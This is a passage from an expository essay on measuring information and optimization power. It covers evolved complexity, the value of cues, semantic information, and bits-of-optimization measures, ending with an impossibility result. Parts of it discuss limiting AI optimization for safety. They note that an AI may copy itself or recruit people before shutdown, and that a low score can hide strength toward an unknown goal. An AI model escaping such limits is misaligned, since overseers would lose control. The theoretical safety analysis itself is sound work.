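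Adami and colleagues tracked this quantity in programs evolving in Avida, the platform that Hazen and colleagues later used for their random programs. The population contained 3,600 programs, each with 100 instructions from a set of 28. They copied themselves with an error rate of 1% per instruction, and programs that performed computations on numbers from their environment received more processing time. The estimated complexity rose in jumps, each when a better program took over. After each jump, the estimate was temporarily too high because irrelevant instructions in the winning program also spread, and mutation took a while to randomize them again.

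For one jump, Adami and colleagues made a more careful estimate by altering the dominant program in up to eight places at once and counting how many variants still worked as well or better. Complexity rose from 49.4 instructions to 55.0 over 203 generations. One instruction equals log₂ 28 ≈ 4.8 bits, so the population gained about 27 bits, or roughly one bit every seven or eight generations. The estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from eight changes to all 100 instructions. When they counted only variants that worked equally well, the estimated increase was 3.0 instructions instead of 5.7.

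They also argue that complexity must increase in a large asexual population if the environment and the genome length are fixed and an organism's fitness depends only on its own genome. Once the population has settled, its entropy is as high as selection allows, so a new variant that takes over can only lower that entropy. These conditions are restrictive. A change in the environment can make stored information worthless, and sexual reproduction can allow harmful mutations to build up.

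Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, object to using conserved sites as a measure. They consider an extreme model in which the effect of every site depends on every other site. A random genome of 5 million sites then acquires only about 17 beneficial mutations before it reaches a local peak, where any single change lowers fitness. Selection now preserves every site, so counting conserved sites at two bits each gives 10 million bits, even though almost the entire sequence is as random as it was at the start.

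In this model a genome has 15 million single-change neighbours, and the chance that a random genome is fitter than all of them is about one in 15 million. A genome on such a peak therefore has only about 24 bits of functional information. The more careful estimate by Adami and colleagues would not solve the problem, because it is also based only on variants close to the dominant genome. Sites in real organisms interact much less than in this model, but they do interact, so a count of conserved sites can greatly overstate what selection has contributed.

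### What a cue is worth to a growing population

Organisms also gain information during their lives, from cues such as the first spring rain. The basic result about the value of such cues comes from gambling. In 1956 John Kelly considered a gambler who divides an entire fortune among the horses in every race. Rivoire and Leibler (2010), in *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments*, derive Kelly's answer and apply it to biology. The fortune grows fastest in the long run if the gambler bets on each horse in proportion to its chance of winning, whatever the odds. Not knowing the result X then lowers the growth rate by its entropy, H(X). A tip Y restores I(X;Y) of that lost growth rate, where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the tip and the result.

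Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, make the same argument about organisms such as desert plants, which have to commit to a way of developing before the year's rainfall is known. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely. A seed can develop into a wet-year type, which leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, or a dry-year type, which leaves 3.5 in a dry year and none in a wet one. If every seed became the wet-year type, the first dry year would wipe out the lineage. Without a cue about the coming year, the best strategy is for half the seeds to develop into each type, so the population grows 3.5-fold in wet years and 1.75-fold in dry ones.

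A perfect cue lets every seed choose correctly. The population then grows 7-fold or 3.5-fold, depending on the year. Either figure is exactly twice the growth without the cue, so the cue is worth one bit per generation. This value equals the entropy of a fair coin and does not depend on the numbers of offspring. A shared cue that is right nine times out of ten is worth about 0.53 bits.

The numbers of offspring affect a cue's value when a wrong choice is not fatal. In another example from Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues, the right type leaves 5 offspring in one kind of year and 3 in the other, while the wrong type always leaves 1. If both kinds of year are equally likely, a perfect cue is worth only about 0.65 bits, although its mutual information with the environment is still one bit. They proved that, in general, a cue's value cannot exceed this mutual information. This limit is the counterpart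 of a limit on how much controllers can gain from observation.

Their proof assumes that the whole population receives the same cue. If each seed has its own sensor, and each sensor is independently right nine times out of ten, 90% of the seeds choose correctly every year instead of 50%. If mistakes are fatal, the population grows 1.8 times as fast as without a cue, a gain of about 0.85 bits, but the mutual information between one seed's signal and the weather is only 0.53 bits. Rivoire and Leibler point out that a population can therefore have better information than any of its members. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, found that the average fitness gain from individually sensed signals is always greater than their mutual information, because selection favours the organisms that happened to sense correctly. Anyone who uses mutual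 information to bound what a group can achieve therefore has to count the information of the whole group.

### Information needed for survival

Mutual information by itself does not distinguish useful information from useless information. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues remark that knowing when the sun rises on Mars is as much information as knowing when it rises on Earth, but few if any organisms on Earth have a use for knowing the Martian sunrise. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) separate useful from useless information, at least in principle, by scrambling the correlations between a system and its surroundings and seeing whether the system lasts as long as before.

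A bird that has hidden its food may well starve if it is moved to a different forest, because the information in its memory no longer matches its surroundings. Moving a rock to a different field makes it no more likely to crumble within a year, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean carries on much as it did before.

To quantify this, one chooses a viability function, which measures how well the system continues to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative of the system's entropy, because living things stay in a small set of organized states. One then makes some states of the environment indistinguishable to the system, choosing them to remove as much information as possible without changing viability. The mutual information that remains is the semantic information. If an animal needs to know which of two places contains food, and also has 1,000 bits of irrelevant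 information about its surroundings, it has 1,001 bits in total but only 1 bit of semantic information.

In a small simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent that starts in the middle knows which one. This knowledge is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The agent can eat from one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish among the three middle places. Merging them leaves about 1.37 bits of semantic information.

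The ring works in the same way. Suppose the sighted controller keeps running only if the marble ends within two slots of slot 0. If we merge the starting slots into groups of three neighbours, the controller picks the shift for a random slot in the marble's group and misses slot 0 by at most two. With five groups of three and one leftover slot, the controller still has about 2.5 of its 4 bits. If the marble has to land exactly in slot 0, the controller needs all 4 bits.

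Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager that moves around a plane, heads for any food it detects and dies when its energy runs out. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of noise in its sense of direction. The expected lifetime hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, then fell sharply. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the distance at which the forager can collect food to the distance at which it can detect it. If the ratio is one half, the forager can tolerate errors of up to 30 degrees to either side, which corresponds to about 2.6 bits per detection. More precise information barely helps, because the forager already reaches the food it detects.

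Sowinski and colleagues say that viability, unlike a utility function, comes from within the system, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that the scientist chooses the viability function. They also concede that their own, which is based on entropy, has flaws. For example, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so low entropy does not guarantee that a system has remained the same kind of thing. Sowinski and colleagues used expected lifetime instead. The result also depends on the time scale, the starting conditions and the boundary between system and environment.

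Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue for survival as the standard because a system must nearly always survive to achieve anything else. This is reasonable for organisms, but much less so for machines that people build for other purposes. A guided missile uses information about its target to destroy itself, so that information has negative value by their measure. Measures based on reproduction have a similar problem, since a chess program can play very well without reproducing.

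The error can be large. If the sighted controller keeps running wherever the marble ends up, scrambling its information about the starting slot has no effect on its survival, so it has no semantic information, even though it brings the marble to slot 0 every time. Replacing viability with the chance that the marble reaches slot 0 fixes this, and the same scrambling procedure then gives 4 bits. But this assigns the goal from outside, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert had set out to avoid.

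## Bits of optimization: how rarely chance does as well

One measure from AI safety theory takes the goal as an input from the start. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked how small a target a process hits within the space of everything that could have happened. The calculation needs a ranking of the outcomes and a reference distribution. One adds up the probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the outcome y that actually occurred, and takes minus the logarithm:

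bits of optimization = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as y)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives an example with eight equally likely outcomes. Reaching the second best takes log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization, because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good. Twenty bits corresponds to a result at least as good occurring by chance about once in a million tries.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a working vehicle. Some arrangements would be faster or safer than the Corolla, but its designers still had to find one from a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The measure therefore counts every arrangement at least as good as the Corolla, whether or not any is better.

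### Functional information with a goal

This is the version of the functional information formula that allows for unequal probabilities, except that it uses position in a preference ordering instead of level of function.

The arithmetic is the same as for functional information, but the probabilities have a different meaning. In functional information they describe a space of configurations, such as all RNA strands of 100 nucleotides, whereas in bits of optimization they describe what would have happened without the optimizer. Bits of optimization also require only a ranking of outcomes, not a scale of how much better one is than another. Altair points out that this ranking need not reflect anyone's preferences. For example, a probe rolling into a crater moves up a ranking in which lower elevations count as better.

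Yudkowsky also treats a high number as evidence of an optimizer, because the number measures how surprised an observer would be by such a good outcome if there were no optimizer. One commenter compares this to a well-known fallacy about p-values. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance does as well only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right that the strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have done, since the bits only measure how badly chance explains the outcome.

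*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) arrives at the same formula from the expected length of a search. If a searcher draws options at random until one lands in the target, and each draw succeeds with probability p, the search takes 1/p draws on average. The paper defines the complexity of the decision as proportional to the logarithm of that number. Each extra bit doubles the expected number of draws, so a 4-bit search takes 16 draws on average and a 20-bit search takes about a million.

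### A tidy room and a ranked ring

A comment under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a room-tidying robot. Without the robot, the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048 and untidy otherwise. The robot leaves it tidy, which counts as log₂ 2048 = 11 bits of optimization. If the robot had failed, the score would have been zero, because every possible outcome is at least as good as an untidy room.

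For the marble on the ring, suppose that slot 0 is the best, slot 1 the second best, and so on down to slot 15. The baseline leaves the marble in its starting slot, so every final slot has probability 1/16. A marble in slot 0 then scores 4 bits, one in slot 1 scores 3, one in slot 3 scores 2, one in slot 7 scores 1 and one in slot 15 scores 0. The sighted controller gets 4 bits every time. The blind controllers leave the marble in a random slot, so their average is

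(1/16) × [log₂(16/1) + log₂(16/2) + … + log₂(16/16)] ≈ 1.23 bits

They get this score without steering anything. It also depends on how finely one ranks the outcomes, as the table shows.

| Controller | Average bits, all 16 slots ranked | Average bits, slot 0 best and the rest tied |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.23 | 0.25 |
| Random | 1.23 | 0.25 |
| Sighted | 4 | 4 |

Altair noticed the same oddity. A random outcome has an even chance of ranking above the median, so the "default" amount of optimization is in some sense one bit. Altair would have expected an average outcome to score zero and the worst to score below zero. Cross and colleagues' parameter k does start from zero, because k = 0 leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged. The KL divergence from the baseline also starts from zero, and is 4 bits for the sighted controller and 0 for the blind ones.

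A limit used for bounded optimization has to account for luck. With all the slots ranked, a controller that never looks at the marble still scores 3 bits or more in one run out of eight, so a limit of 2 bits on every run would fail it. A limit on the average over many runs avoids this problem, but it has to allow for the 1.23 bits that such a controller averages by chance.

Low scores can also be misleading. A controller that always sends the marble to slot 15 steers exactly as well as the sighted controller, but it scores 0 bits, less than the blind controllers. If the ranking were reversed, it would score 4 bits. A low score therefore shows weakness only with respect to one ranking, and an AI system with an unknown goal may be strong with respect to another.

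If we search through rankings until one gives a high score, we are again choosing the goal after the fact, a problem that Altair, in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, calls "a bit of a paradox". Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that naming a goal shorten the total description of what happens, including the description of the goal. Suppose the random controller leaves the marble in slot 11. Naming slot 11 as the goal takes 4 bits and saves only the 4 bits needed to report where the marble ended. For ten runs of the sighted controller, naming slot 0 still takes 4 bits but saves 40.

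### Trajectories and their defaults

Altair adapted the measure to deterministic systems, in which each state leads to exactly one next state. Such a system traces a path through its states, called a trajectory, and optimization is movement up the ordering along that path. If P(x) is the reference probability of a state at least as good as x, Altair defines the relative optimization from state x to state y as

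log₂(P(x)/P(y))

The gain is the final state's score minus the starting state's score. Staying in the same state gives 0 bits, and moving to a lower-scoring state gives a negative number. On the ring, the sighted controller gains 4 bits when the marble starts in slot 15, 1 bit when it starts in slot 1, and 0 bits when it starts in slot 0. Its average gain is about 2.77 bits. A constant controller gains nothing on average, because the marble is on average as well placed at the start as at the end. Measuring gains therefore removes the 1.23 bits that a constant controller would score by chance.

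Some systems move up or down the ordering by themselves. For these, Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) subtracts the average gain over a set of starting conditions and calls the result counterfactual optimization. The result depends heavily on which set is chosen. If the set is the 16 starting slots with the sighted controller always attached, the average gain is 2.77 bits. A run from slot 15 then scores 1.23 bits, and a run from slot 0 scores −2.77 bits. The controller's average score is exactly zero, because its own average gain is what gets subtracted.

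To avoid this, the set has to include starting conditions with other controllers, or none. In a comment on *Meaning & Agency*, a 2023 essay by Abram Demski, Altair suggests averaging over every possible trajectory. The average would include optimizers, but the other trajectories would outweigh them, provided most of those climb much less. If there are 99 constant controllers for each sighted one, the average gain is 0.03 bits, and the sighted controller scores about 2.74. If half the controllers are sighted, it scores 1.38. The same device moving the same marble scores lower when optimizers are common, so the problem of choosing a reference distribution has become one of choosing starting conditions.

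Altair says these measures help describe bottle caps. Water in a capped bottle stays where it is, so its relative optimization is zero. But if most bottles in the comparison have no cap and lose their water, the average gain is negative and the capped bottle gets a positive score. A commenter objects that a cap instead fails to be an optimizer because it stops keeping the water in when its surroundings change. Altair proposes separate measures for this kind of robustness.

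The score also depends on when one measures it. Altair observes that a trajectory may get worse before it gets better, as when an agent invests. If a controller sends the marble to slot 15 on its first move and to slot 0 on its second, it scores 0 bits after one move and 4 after two. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers several rules for choosing when to measure, such as a fixed deadline or a test of whether the system has settled, and finds that each adds another free parameter. A deadline is workable for a factory robot with a daily task, but much less reassuring for an AI system that might spend years gathering resources before using them.

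### Dividing by the resources used

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence is better measured by dividing bits of optimization by the resources used. He was replying to a senior AI researcher who had suggested quantifying a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth, which Yudkowsky counts among the resources. By his measure evolution is stupid compared with human engineers, who need far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species, although they cannot yet build a butterfly.

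A commenter on the essay argues for dividing the bits by the resources used, because if resources are ignored, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A random searcher needs about 16 tries to achieve 4 bits, or a quarter of a bit per try, while the sighted controller gets its 4 bits from a single move. For 20 bits, the random searcher needs about a million tries, or 0.00002 bits per try.

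In the discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), one side argued that the measure already accounts for the resources used, without being divided by them. For example, an AI that will be smashed in a year unless it produces something will score zero if it spends the year on an exhaustive search. This argument works when slowness makes the outcome worse, but not for resources that don't affect how outcomes are ranked, such as electricity that someone else pays for.

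There is no obvious unit to divide the bits of optimization by. A system can work quickly but use a lot of energy, so bits per second and bits per joule may rank two systems in opposite orders. Altair and Dovetail reserve the term "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, whereas Yudkowsky used it for the number of bits itself.

For a safety limit, the undivided number is the relevant one, because a system that uses an entire data center to hit a one-in-a-trillion target is inefficient but still hits it. The limit must also specify a time period, because bits accumulate. A sighted controller that runs 100 separate rings scores 400 bits, since it brings all the marbles to slot 0, which would happen by chance with probability 1/16¹⁰⁰. Yudkowsky notes a similar ambiguity about the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did their work once, but the machine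 has to find winning moves again in every game.

### Does the number depend on what the observer knows?

Probabilities describe someone's uncertainty, and several commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* find it strange to use them to define a property of the world. Learning how an agent works would seem to make its results less surprising and therefore less optimized. One commenter says that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything.

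The surprise is measured for a hypothetical observer who assumes there is no optimizer. Knowing how the robot works doesn't change the probability that the room would be tidy without it. Learning more about the room can change the score, and even raise it. If an unattended room turns out to be tidy only once in 4,096 times, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 12. Anyone who would rather not rely on a hypothetical can run a controlled experiment instead, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot and recording what happens each time.

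This answers the objection about knowing the robot, but not the one about knowing the room. If the second room is an exact copy of the first, it will presumably stay untidy every time, so the baseline probability of a tidy room is zero and the robot's score is infinite. To get 11 bits, the experimenter has to vary the rooms and decide which features to vary. Similarly, on the ring, an observer who knows that the marble starts in slot 11 gives it no chance of being in slot 0 if left alone, so the sighted controller scores infinitely many bits. If the observer knows that it starts in slot 0, the controller scores zero bits. The controller scores 4 bits for an observer who knows the ring but not the starting slot.

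The experiment also becomes impractical for strong optimization, where safety researchers would most want it. It takes about 2,000 rooms without a robot to find one that is tidy. For a 40-bit outcome, it would take about a trillion trials without the optimizer to get one equally good result by chance. Researchers therefore have to calculate strong optimization from a model of the default, and the result is only as accurate as the model. Yudkowsky concedes that exact values can't be calculated for the vast majority of real problems, and offers the measure as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

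### Easy buttons

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objects that pressing a button that brings about the best possible world scores vastly more bits than pressing one beside it that delivers a taco, although both are equally easy to press. The scores differ because the measure depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it.

One reply is to change the baseline. If the default is that somebody presses one of the two buttons at random, the best possible world has probability 1/2 and choosing it takes 1 bit. But then the number of bits depends mostly on the default distribution, which is the same commenter's complaint about tacos in Berkeley and in the desert.

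Yudkowsky gives a different answer, in reply to a commenter who compares climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many peaks. Both can score the same, but the second seems more powerful. He says this is a question about effort, which depends on who is searching. To a far more capable mind, chess might look like a trivial problem that a short program solves. A measure of how impressive a solution is to humans would have to be more complicated, because it would require a good deal of information about humans.

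In safety work, a measure of effect is more useful than a measure of difficulty, because an AI that can cause a disaster by pressing a button is dangerous however little skill it takes. Yet the repaired baseline gives such an AI a low score. If one of the two buttons destroys a city, random pressing destroys it half the time, so a system that does so on purpose scores only 1 bit. A limit stated in bits therefore protects against disasters only if they are rare under the baseline. Bits also don't measure how much an outcome matters. Conversely, *How to measure optimisation power* points out that a solution ten thousand bits harder to find may be only slightly better, which is one motive for measures that use the size of gains.

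### Removing the agent from the baseline

Demski discusses Yudkowsky's example of a friend driving to the airport. The baseline has to leave out the friend's competence, and Demski suspects that any algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector", because it must identify the agent before it can selectively forget it. If so, the measure could confirm that something is an agent once somebody has found it, but could not be used to find agents.

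Altair replies that people do this without much trouble. To judge a friend's competence, one can imagine what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agrees that it is often clear in practice but doubts that there is a satisfying mathematical version.

Altair's toolbox includes a method for locating optimizers, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to fixed rules. One changes a few cells, reruns the grid and checks whether it still moves up the ordering. If it doesn't, the optimizer is plausibly located at the changed cells. The test can give the wrong location when the change creates a moving pattern that crashes into the optimizer, because the blank cells where the pattern started were never part of the optimizer. Altair hopes that changing one cell at a time would prevent most such cases. The test also requires a grid already known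 to optimize for a stated ordering, so it can only narrow down where the optimizer is.

Demski would rather replace the artificial baseline with Alice's own beliefs. Under this proposal, Alice regards Bob as optimizing for a goal if she would copy his choice after learning it, were she pursuing that goal herself. Suppose Alice wants the marble in slot 0 but cannot see where it starts. If she learns that the sighted controller has chosen a shift of 5, she will choose 5 too. But learning that the constant controller has chosen 3 gives her no reason to prefer 3 to any other shift.

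This yields only a yes or no, whereas Yudkowsky's measure yields a number. Demski suggests measuring degrees of optimization by asking whose choice Alice would still follow after learning somebody else's, but a commenter found that the resulting order is inconsistent. Suppose the goal is to guess a hidden coin toss. Yvonne is right three times in four, Zoe is right 99 times in 100, and Xavier knows nothing about the coin but signals whenever Zoe is wrong. Alice would follow Zoe over Yvonne, and Yvonne over Xavier. But she would not always follow Zoe over Xavier, because she would abandon Zoe's guess whenever Xavier signaled. No score in bits can reproduce this pattern, because if Zoe scored higher than Yvonne and Yvonne scored higher than Xavier, Zoe would have to score higher than Xavier.

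The need to locate the agent is a serious obstacle to discovering unknown optimizers, for instance inside a neural network. It is less of a problem for an engineer who wants to limit a particular AI system and knows which machine to switch off. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes the natural procedure, which is to replace the system with a fixed reference agent, possibly one that does nothing, and measure other agents against it. The replacement has to start before the system has acted, because if the system has already copied itself elsewhere or persuaded people to work for it, the baseline will still include much of its optimization after the original machine is switched off.

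## Measures that use the size of gains, and an impossibility result

Measuring optimization in bits requires only a ranking of outcomes, which is enough when every action leads to one known outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking may not determine which of two agents did better. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* compares a risky agent that achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise with a steady agent that achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best 1% of the time. If the four outcomes are worth 10, 9, 1 and 0, the risky agent averages 5.5 and the steady one about 8.9. If the ranking stays the same but the values are 10, 2, 1 and 0, the risky agent still averages 5.5 and the steady one only about 2.

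Numbers like these make up a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the usual advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

One can also average Yudkowsky's bits over the possible outcomes, but this can rank options differently from expected utility. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel show this in *Optimisation Measures* with three outcomes that have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. A safe option always gives the middle outcome, so its expected utility is 3. A gamble gives the worst or the best outcome with equal probability, so its expected utility is 2. The worst outcome scores 0 bits, the middle log₂(3/2) ≈ 0.58 and the best log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. The gamble therefore averages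 0.79 bits and the safe option 0.58, even though the gamble's expected utility is below the default average of about 2.33.

Alex Altair had described the underlying problem in 2012, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. Suppose two optimizers each reach an outcome worth 10, and each had a one-in-ten chance of doing at least as well by default. Both score 3.3 bits. But if the best available outcome was worth 11 for the first and 1,000 for the second, the second fell much further short of what it could have achieved.

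Utilities are difficult to use in a measure of optimization because their scale is arbitrary. The standard justification for them is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices between gambles meet some weak conditions of rationality acts as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. The agent's preferences determine this function except for its unit and zero point, which are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 therefore describe the same preferences as 0, 30 and 40, or as 100, 103 and 104. A measure of optimization that gives different results for these three lists depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

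### Measuring from the worst outcome

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, also by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, tries to avoid this by measuring every utility from the worst outcome. Yudkowsky's measure uses the share of default probability that lies on outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The modified measure uses the share of default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards, that comes from those outcomes:

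score(x) = −log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(worst)) over outcomes y at least as good as x ÷ the same sum over all outcomes ]

Changing the unit or the zero point doesn't affect this ratio. In the example, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total, so it scores about 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0, because the only outcome below it is the worst one, which contributes nothing to the total. The gamble therefore averages 0.40 bits and again beats the safe option. Another problem is that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted the second best of three outcomes to score more when it is nearly as good as the best, but under this formula it scores 0 however good it is.

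The measure also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose we add a fourth outcome worth −1,000 that has no chance of occurring, by default or under any option. The score of the best outcome rises from 0.81 bits to 1.58, and that of the middle one from 0 to 0.58. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but under their formula the score rises towards Yudkowsky's original number. Measured from −1,000, the three real outcomes are worth 1,000, 1,003 and 1,004, so the differences between them hardly matter and the score depends almost entirely on their probabilities. Whichever way the score moves, its dependence on an impossible outcome is a good reason to reject the measure.

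A commenter suggested measuring utility from the default instead of the worst outcome, so that somebody who turns $1,000 into $1,000,000 gets more credit than somebody who already had the million. But the default expected utility would then be zero, and the formula divides by it.

### Utility as description length

John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) measures optimization in bits in a different way, using description length. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more likely things, using log₂(1/q) bits for something of probability q. Wentworth proposes that optimizing the world means reducing the number of bits needed to describe it in a particular code. For someone building a house, the code comes from a model in which there is probably a house. A finished house takes fewer bits to describe in this code than a pile of lumber, so building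 the house shortens the description.

Any utility function over a finite set of outcomes can be turned into such a code. Give each outcome the probability

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of 2^u(x) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number of bits needed to describe x is then

log₂(1/q(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x)

Since Z is the same for every outcome, raising expected utility by 1 shortens the average description by exactly 1 bit. In the three-outcome example, Z = 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The safe option averages 1.64 bits and the gamble 2.64, so the safe option is better by 1 bit, which matches its advantage of 1 in expected utility.

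The equivalence is exact, so these bits are only units of utility under another name. If we write the same preferences as 0, 6 and 8, the safe option becomes 2 bits better. Wentworth acknowledges that each utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for each choice of scale. An earlier paper, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), explicitly includes the exchange rate between utility and information as a "temperature". As the temperature approaches zero, all the probability moves to the outcome with the highest utility.

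One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspects that real systems choose better options more often without always choosing the best. The scale would then be meaningful, because it would show how large a difference has to be before the system responds to it. In reply, the commenter was asked where the scale would come from. One could perhaps estimate it from a system's choices, but it would then describe how consistently the system chooses, not how much the system changes the world.

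Wentworth's aim was to give goals a meaning in information theory. The average description length equals the entropy of the actual outcomes plus their KL divergence from the target model q, so an optimizer can reduce it by making the world more predictable or more like the target. This split also depends on the scale of the utilities. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the safe option and the gamble both have a KL divergence of 1.64 bits from the target, and the gamble's description length is greater only because of its 1 bit of entropy. When the utilities are doubled to 0, 6 and 8, entropy accounts for only half of the difference in description length.

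### Rates of change

In 2012 Altair wanted a measure of how strongly a process is optimizing at each moment. It should be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. A constant positive value should also make expected utility grow exponentially, because Altair thought it natural for optimizers to improve themselves and so get better and better returns. The rate of change by itself meets only the first condition, since a constant rate produces growth in a straight line. Dividing by expected utility gives exponential growth, but it gives the wrong sign whenever expected utility is negative. Altair therefore tentatively proposed

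rate of change of expected utility ÷ |expected utility|

where the bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. This removes the unit but not the zero point. For a single step from a default to a result, *Optimisation Measures* uses the change in expected utility divided by the size of the default. The safe option then scores 0.29 and the gamble −0.14. If we add 100 to every utility, which changes nobody's preferences, the scores shrink to 0.007 and −0.003. If the default expected utility happens to be zero, the formula breaks down.

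Altair defended a natural zero by arguing that a system with no resources cannot do anything. A commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* replied that Altair was confusing how good the world is now with the means of improving it later. The commenter is right, since a charity that has just spent its last dollar on vaccines may have left the world in a very good state. The same commenter rejected the demand for exponential growth, arguing that expected utility should grow exponentially only if optimization power is growing.

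### Six conditions and what satisfies them

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote down what they wanted from a measure and asked whether anything could provide it. Their measure takes a default distribution p, an achieved distribution a and a utility function u, and returns a number OP(p, a, u). They set six formal conditions:

1. **Continuity.** Small changes in p, a or u produce only small changes in the score.
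2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. **Invariance under translation.** Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** If a has the same expected utility as p, the score is 0.
5. **Strict monotonicity.** Of two achieved distributions, the one with higher expected utility has the higher score.
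6. **Convex-linearity.** If a coin toss decides between two actions, the score is the average of the two actions' scores, and likewise for uneven odds.

Convex-linearity comes from the analogy with information theory, where entropy is the average of the information carried by individual outcomes. An informal seventh condition was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". The measure should lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about utility directly.

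Their Proposition 1 says that the only measures meeting all six conditions are rescaled versions of expected utility. The proof takes four steps.

If f(x) is the score for achieving outcome x with certainty, then by convex-linearity the OP of any distribution a is the expectation of f under a. So f behaves like a utility function.

By strict monotonicity and continuity, f ranks all gambles in the same order as u. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two utility functions that rank all gambles in the same order can differ only in their unit and zero point, so f(x) = c·u(x) + d for some constants c > 0 and d.

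The fourth condition fixes the zero point. The expectation of f under the default has to be 0, so d must be −c times the default expected utility. That leaves

OP(p, a, u) = c × (expected utility under a − expected utility under p)

where c can depend on p and u but not on a. Finally, the two invariance conditions restrict c. Multiplying every utility by a positive number must divide c by that number, and adding a constant to every utility must leave c unchanged. Conversely, any continuous, positive choice of c that does both gives a measure that meets all six conditions. (One has to exclude utility functions that value every outcome equally. Otherwise, shrinking the differences between utilities to nothing would make the score jump to zero, which violates continuity.)

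In the three-outcome example, the safe option raises expected utility by 2/3 and the gamble lowers it by 1/3. Any measure that meets the six conditions must therefore give the gamble a negative score half the size of the safe option's, with only the unit left to choose.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested two measures that express the same improvement in different units. The first counts the improvement in standard deviations under the default distribution, which gives the safe option 0.39 and the gamble −0.20. The second divides the improvement by the largest one possible, which gives 0.4 and −0.2. If a marble on the ring is worth 1 in slot 0 and 0 anywhere else, the sighted controller scores 3.87 on the first measure and 1 on the second, while the blind controllers score 0 on both.

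The proposition rules out a new concept of optimization only if one accepts the informal seventh condition. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call the proposition moderately strong evidence and leave open whether some subtler choice of c could be interesting. In the standard-deviation version, guaranteed success at an all-or-nothing goal that happens by default with probability s gets a score of √((1 − s)/s), which is about 1,000 for a one-in-a-million target. So a measure can meet all six conditions and still give higher scores for hitting smaller targets, although its scores will not be in bits.

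Even a measure that doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point fails to put different goals on one scale. A commenter imagined two copies of the same agent, one with an easy goal and one with an impossible goal, and asked whether they should get the same score. One person replied that the copy with the easy goal probably has more optimization power. If so, a low score may reflect a hard goal rather than a weak agent.

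### Which condition to give up

The conditions that tie the score to expected utility are open to question. In a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, a reader who wants to maximize expected income compares taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job pays more, but it is hard to see why the robbery should require less optimization power. One reply was that we may want to give credit only for useful optimization. The example separates a result's difficulty from its desirability, and expected utility measures only desirability.

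Altair would drop utility functions, on the view that only agents need them, because agents have to choose between actions with uncertain results. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, simply moves in a direction that reduces the error. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* objects that most interesting environments are uncertain in practice, so comparing optimizers requires numbers anyway.

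Yudkowsky had suggested a compromise in *Measuring Optimization Power*. If one knows the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan, one can measure how rare it is for a plan to have an expected utility as high as the chosen plan's. The safe option then never ranks below the gamble, and the unit and zero point of utility don't matter. But the score depends on which plans one counts, and it again ignores how much better one plan is than another.

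### The least disturbance that would do as well

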